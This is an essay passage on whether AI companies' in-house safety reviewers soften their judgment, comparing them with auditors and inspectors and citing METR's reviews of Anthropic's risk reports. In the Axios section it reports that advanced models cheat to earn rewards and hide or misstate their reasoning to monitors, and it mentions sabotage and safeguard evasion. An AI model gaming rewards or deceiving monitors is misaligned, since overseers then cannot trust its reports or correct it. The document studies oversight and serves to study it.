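A company doesn't need AI safety specialists for every check. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Audits of a model need these scarce specialists and go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards. Ordinary computer security auditors can do much of the work on access controls and monitoring. Checking who can overrule a safety finding needs even less knowledge of AI. A company could keep its specialists for the tests that need them and use people from other professions elsewhere, though this would not remove the blind spots in the tests.

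### Auditors, analysts and inspectors compared with safety staff

The studies of older professions are more useful for predicting how safety staff will behave where the working conditions are similar. The table compares six working conditions, and the last column shows which way each one probably pushes safety staff. "Softer" can mean softer judgment or softer reporting.

| Feature | Auditors | Analysts | Government inspectors | Embedded safety staff | Likely push on safety staff |
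|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The client | An employer that may earn fees from the company | The government | The company, often partly in shares | Softer |
| Legal liability | Investors can sue and regulators can fine | Some, mostly for the employer | Very little personally | Very little personally | Softer |
| Professional licence | Yes | American stock analysts must register, but credit analysts need no licence | Usually none, but the law gives them powers | None | Softer |
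| Checkable outcome | Restatements and bankruptcies, often years later | Profits and defaults | Recalls, accidents and bank failures | Broken safeguards quickly, disasters rarely | Stricter on common faults, softer on rare dangers |
| A successor who re-examines the work | A new partner after five to seven years in many countries | Often, and rivals judge the same company | Often, and compulsory in some jobs | No usual handover date | Softer |
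| Daily contact | Weeks or months a year | Calls and meetings | A few days, or years for residents | All year | Both ways |

AI companies pay the safety researchers who check them, just as audit clients pay their auditors. But an audit firm has a reputation to protect with its other clients, and a partner who loses one client can work for the rest, whereas a safety researcher has only one employer. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were in much the same position as safety researchers, although FAA managers, whom the government paid, also gave way to Boeing.

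An auditor who approves false accounts can be sued and may lose her licence, so she has a personal reason not to be lenient. If a safety researcher approves a dangerous model, any lawsuit will most likely be against the company, and no professional body can bar her from practising. When an executive presses her to approve a model, she also can't answer, as an auditor can, that her profession forbids her to sign.

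Liability can also discourage candour. A company that expects lawsuits may prefer its staff not to put their worries in writing, because a written warning could end up in court. A law California passed in 2025 should make speaking up less frightening, because it protects employees who assess catastrophic AI risks if they report certain dangers.

How soon anyone can check a reviewer's verdict depends on the kind of risk. If she says that a model's safeguards are hard to get around, users may prove her wrong within days of release. Such quick feedback, which auditors seldom get, should keep safety staff careful about common faults.

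Rare disasters give little feedback on a reviewer's judgment. At roughly one major release every 110 days, a company would make about 33 in ten years. If each release carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, the company would have a 72% chance of avoiding one for the whole decade. At 5% per release, it would have an 18% chance. Ten quiet years would be only moderate evidence that the risk was 1% rather than 5%, and after two or three, nobody could tell a careful reviewer from a lenient one. Meanwhile, each release without a disaster makes those who warned about it look a little foolish.

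The lack of a successor is probably one of the more important differences. Loan officers in Argentina and audit partners in China became stricter when someone else was about to read their files. An auditor's successor has to start from last year's balance sheet, so old errors carry forward and the successor can find them. Even when a safety researcher hands over her job, her successor normally gets a new model to test and has little reason to reopen the approval of one the company has already replaced. The company could create a reason by having a second team retest a few old models each year and compare the results with the original reports.

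Daily contact is the only tie that clearly both helps and harms safety reviews. Safety staff can learn from a remark in a meeting that developers took a shortcut in training a model, long before an outside reviewer could find it in a document. But they also hear every day how hard the developers have worked and how much a delay would hurt, which can soften their judgment.

The features in the table aren't equally important, so counting how often "softer" appears doesn't measure the danger. Government inspectors also have little personal liability and usually no licence to lose, and many have still remained independent, including the two who took Southwest's missed inspections to Congress. But they had the law behind them and a legislature to complain to.

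### Internal audit and protected safety units

Two proposals would change some of these conditions while keeping safety staff inside the company. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and has, at least by design, unrestricted access to information. The company could employ the auditors itself, hire an outside firm, or appoint its own chief auditor and bring in outside specialists. Using employees would put the company's secrets at less risk, but using outsiders would raise fewer doubts about independence.

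An auditor could be useful without repeating the safety tests. She could compare a reviewer's first draft with the version executives saw, and ask who had removed a finding and why. At the FDIC, routinely comparing drafts would have shown how often managers altered examiners' findings. Such comparisons would expose softer reporting if the reviewer had written the problem down at some stage. They would do little about softer judgment or a shared blind spot, because no draft would mention the problem.

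Caputo wants the safety teams themselves to be "independent within the lab", like the Federal Reserve within the American government. The board would have to approve appointments, members would be protected from removal, and a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. His example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which in 2024 decided which of the testing team's findings to send to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

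The group's members also changed every year. Caputo counts this as a weakness because it leaves little time to build up knowledge. The evidence on successors suggests it could also be a strength, provided members write down their reasons and the next members read them. Otherwise the company would lose the knowledge without gaining a check.

Protection from removal would help a reviewer who sees a problem and fears for her job, but it would not change her friendships, her training or her belief in the mission. A separate fund would weaken the equity tie only if she were also paid in something other than company shares. Caputo accepts that independent teams would slow companies down and might not be enough, since OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. The Federal Reserve is also only a partly reassuring model, because Beim found timidity among the New York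 Fed's examiners.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors, is supposed to consist of trustees with no financial interest in the company. But the trustees can't test models themselves, so they rely on what others tell them, including employees who own shares. The filing also gives employees other than the founders a special class of stock with votes on limited matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Safety staff therefore have a small role in governing the company, which may give them influence but also puts them among the people the trust is meant to restrain.

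Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. They would have daily contact with its staff and probably a similar technical background, but their employers could forbid them to own its shares. If these evaluators and Anthropic's own safety staff each wrote down a confidential estimate of a new model's risks before discussing it, a consistent gap between the two groups would suggest that equity or the company's mission affects judgment. To tell which, Anthropic would also need safety staff of its own who believed in the mission but were paid entirely in cash.

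## What the record of AI companies shows so far

The public record of AI companies consists mainly of outside reviews of the companies' risk reports, one exchange of tests between rivals, some resignations, and what employees tell reporters. This is only indirect evidence about familiarity, because none of it shows how safety staff's judgments vary with how long they have worked at a company or how close they are to its developers. Confidential estimates from safety staff and outside evaluators would be much better evidence.

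### Inside and outside verdicts on the same risks

Since 2025 Anthropic has published reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covers the risk of harm from misalignment, in which models act on aims their makers did not intend. METR and a second team inside Anthropic reviewed that report.

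Three more METR reviews followed in 2026. In May, METR (2026) assessed the material on AI automating research in Anthropic's February report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, METR (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

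| Anthropic's report | Its rating of the risk | METR on the rating | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, sabotage by models | Very low, not fully negligible | Saw no significant risk | Some conclusions possibly overconfident |
| February 2026, automated research | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
| August 2026, misalignment | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
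| August 2026, automated research | Low | Agreed | A warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR broadly agreed with all four ratings and objected mostly to the evidence behind them. In the February report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field supported the same conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published a second version of its review to cover the changes.

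The October review had a similar result. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A low rating that depends on limited abilities may not last long when models are improving quickly.

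Anthropic's staff had noticed some of these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and might realise more often that they are being tested. According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter related to chemical and biological weapons. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further disclosures, including a case in which AI agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

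These disclosures are evidence against the idea that safety staff at Anthropic have stopped reporting bad news. The filter gap went undetected for eleven months, but familiarity need not be the cause, since a reviewer with no ties to the people who built the filter could also miss a technical fault for that long.

### Just under a factor of two

Inside and outside verdicts differed most clearly on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator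 implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In November, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed this threshold, and said the August report had understated the acceleration.

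METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day, put the pace by October at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, went further in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

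Most studies of auditors can't compare what a reviewer noticed with what the reviewer published, but here we can, because the report has two versions. Anthropic had noticed that the figure might exceed two but left this doubt out of the public statement, so the problem was softer reporting rather than missed evidence. The case was mild, since the public wording matched the company's central estimate. Still, an estimate just below a threshold deserves some suspicion, as do profits that narrowly beat a target.

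Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote in reply that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Days before METR published, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

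Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a broader defence in October, in reply to criticism from the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin rather than from METR. He admitted some mistakes and said that a company like his should face harsh criticism nearly every day. He also repeated Anthropic's long-standing argument that it can do more to raise industry standards by working at the frontier of AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply.

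### Familiarity, haste, secrecy or disagreement

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which is part of why the public saw less than METR did. Secrecy can't explain the October criticism, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the August report and still found its case inadequate.

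Haste could explain the miscounted survey answer and the small sample. Anthropic was also struggling to keep its tests useful, because its best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy for its models. But a team with plenty of time can also run a poor survey, and there is no direct evidence of how much time this team had.

There is better evidence for ordinary disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. An auditor can often point to an accounting rule, but two careful safety researchers may read the same test results differently. Even METR's team was not unanimous about the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

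If familiarity softens judgment, insiders should be more lenient than outsiders, and METR did find weaknesses in Anthropic's case each time. But an outside reviewer's job is to look for weaknesses, so METR would probably have found some anyway. Anthropic also had a financial interest in reassuring conclusions, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public during 2026. Its staff were also assessing their own company's safeguards, which is a self-review threat. The published reports don't show which sentences safety staff wrote and which their managers changed.

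Direct evidence therefore supports secrecy and ordinary disagreement as causes, while familiarity remains possible but unproven. If familiarity were a major cause, Anthropic's newest safety staff should agree with METR more often than its longest-serving staff do.

### What METR depends on

Comparing Anthropic's verdicts with METR's is useful only if METR is reasonably independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

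METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it needs AI companies' cooperation. It acknowledges that several of them have given it access and tokens, which are credits for using their models. METR therefore has a reason not to offend these companies, just as stock analysts have a reason not to offend the managers they need access to. But because METR works with several companies, it also has a reputation to protect, as a large audit firm does.

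Anthropic could also have blocked METR's October review or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that its feedback led to only minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. It warned that the redactions left readers depending on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

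Gyges published his criticism in September, before the two autumn reviews. Those reviews show that METR was willing to embarrass Anthropic in public, but it may still have missed things it should have found. When METR and Anthropic agree that a risk is low, they may both be right, or they may have missed the same danger because their people have similar training.

More contact did not obviously make METR gentler. Its October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. For the November assessment, METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They then challenged the company's public statements more specifically. The two reviews covered different subjects and eleven weeks is short, but the result fits the view that closeness at first gives reviewers more knowledge.

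METR's contact with Anthropic is becoming much closer. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic will have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto should reduce the pressure on what they report, but the closer contact should also give them more chances to grow attached to the people they check. METR could learn whether that happens by having colleagues who stay outside Anthropic review some of the same evidence.

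### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, and both companies published the results in August. If loyalty to colleagues strongly affected their judgment, we would expect each team to have judged its rival's models more harshly than its own.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each reported both strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini in some tests of whether users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic's models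 also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual errors, which prevented some mistakes but made them less useful.

Praising a competitor's model is mildly against a company's interest, so Anthropic's result is some evidence that its staff could judge fairly. But each team knew that the other would soon publish an assessment of its employer's models, which gave both a reason to be polite. Much of the testing was also automated, which left less room for personal loyalty. And both teams were assessing models that were already on sale, so neither had to tell a colleague to delay a launch.

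A stricter test would have both teams assess an unreleased model from each company, without knowing each other's verdicts. If each team was more lenient towards its own company's model, the test would show the size of the difference but not whether loyalty, money or better knowledge of that model caused it.

### The people who left OpenAI

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI then broke up the team. Leike had worked there for more than three years, long enough for familiarity to have some effect, but he still became one of its best-known critics.

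The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff criticise them openly, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories believed that staff could see dangers but had reason to fear speaking about them, so the letter is evidence about whether staff report problems more than about whether closeness softens their judgment.

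OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved the handful of members to other jobs. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. The closure is weak evidence about how safety reviewers judge models, because OpenAI had set up the team in 2024 mainly to help employees and the public understand its mission. Some critics saw the closure as a further retreat from safety, but closing a team can weaken a company's oversight even if the members' judgment never softened.

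### Dissent among those who stayed

Employees who stay at a company and still object are better evidence that closeness does not soften everyone's judgment, because they remain in daily contact with the developers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

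The sources said that models trained by trial and error had become better at cheating to earn rewards, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Some bank examiners at JPMorgan also reportedly wanted to be tougher than their managers did.

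Both companies partly accepted the concern in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

If working beside developers always made people trust their models, few employees would talk this way. Many of Anthropic's staff also had a lot of money at stake in its shares. Mills therefore gives a good reason to reject the strongest version of the familiarity threat, in which nearly everyone inside a company comes to share the developers' views.

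The Axios article doesn't show how common dissent is. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the thousands who work at the two companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Nor does it establish how many of the two dozen review models for a living. Those who do may have told Axios things they left out of their official assessments, in which case the fault would be in their reporting rather than their judgment.

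Employees can also voice concern publicly without defying their employer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and helped write the internal review of its 2025 report, said publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. He was quoting an essay by Amodei, his chief executive, and so was agreeing with him. Saying the same thing at a company whose leader denied the danger would have taken more independence.

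Growing danger from the models could also hide some softening. Suppose a reviewer at first objects to any release with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, but after three years among the developers tolerates up to 3%. If the models' risk rises from 0.5% to 10% over those years, she approves the first model and objects to the last, so she seems to have become stricter. Yet she would now approve a model with a 2% risk, which she would have opposed at the start.

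### Why departures are hard to read

Someone who resigns in protest is more likely to make the news than a colleague who gradually comes to accept the company's view. In a made-up example, 40 of 100 safety researchers soften over three years. Fifteen of the other 60 resign, and three criticise the company in public. Anyone who judged the staff by those three critics would miss the 40 who softened, and the same three could have spoken out if nobody had softened.

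The resignations also raise the share of remaining researchers who have softened from 40% to 47% (40 out of 85), although nobody else has changed their mind. Someone who then surveyed the staff might attribute the extra seven percentage points to closeness, when the departures caused them. Studies of stock analysts face a similar problem if the less biased analysts drop out early.

People also resign for reasons unrelated to a model's risks, such as exhaustion, a better offer or a quarrel with a manager. Those who leave over safety may not object to working closely with developers. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and did similar work there. Silence is also hard to interpret, because some former employees have nothing to complain about, while others may fear legal trouble or the loss of their shares, which OpenAI once threatened in its exit terms.

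Staying doesn't prove that someone has adapted, either. A strict reviewer may stay because she wins enough arguments to make the job worthwhile. The public may not hear about those wins, such as when she persuades developers to fix a dangerous fault before launch.

A company could make departures much easier to interpret by recording every safety researcher's confidential risk estimates, starting in their first month. It could then compare people hired at the same time, including those who later left. If those who left had given higher estimates from the start than those who stayed, selection would explain at least part of the difference. If both groups had started with similar estimates, and those who stayed gave lower ones when they rated the same test cases again, that would be much better evidence of softening. An outside expert would still have to judge which estimates were more accurate.
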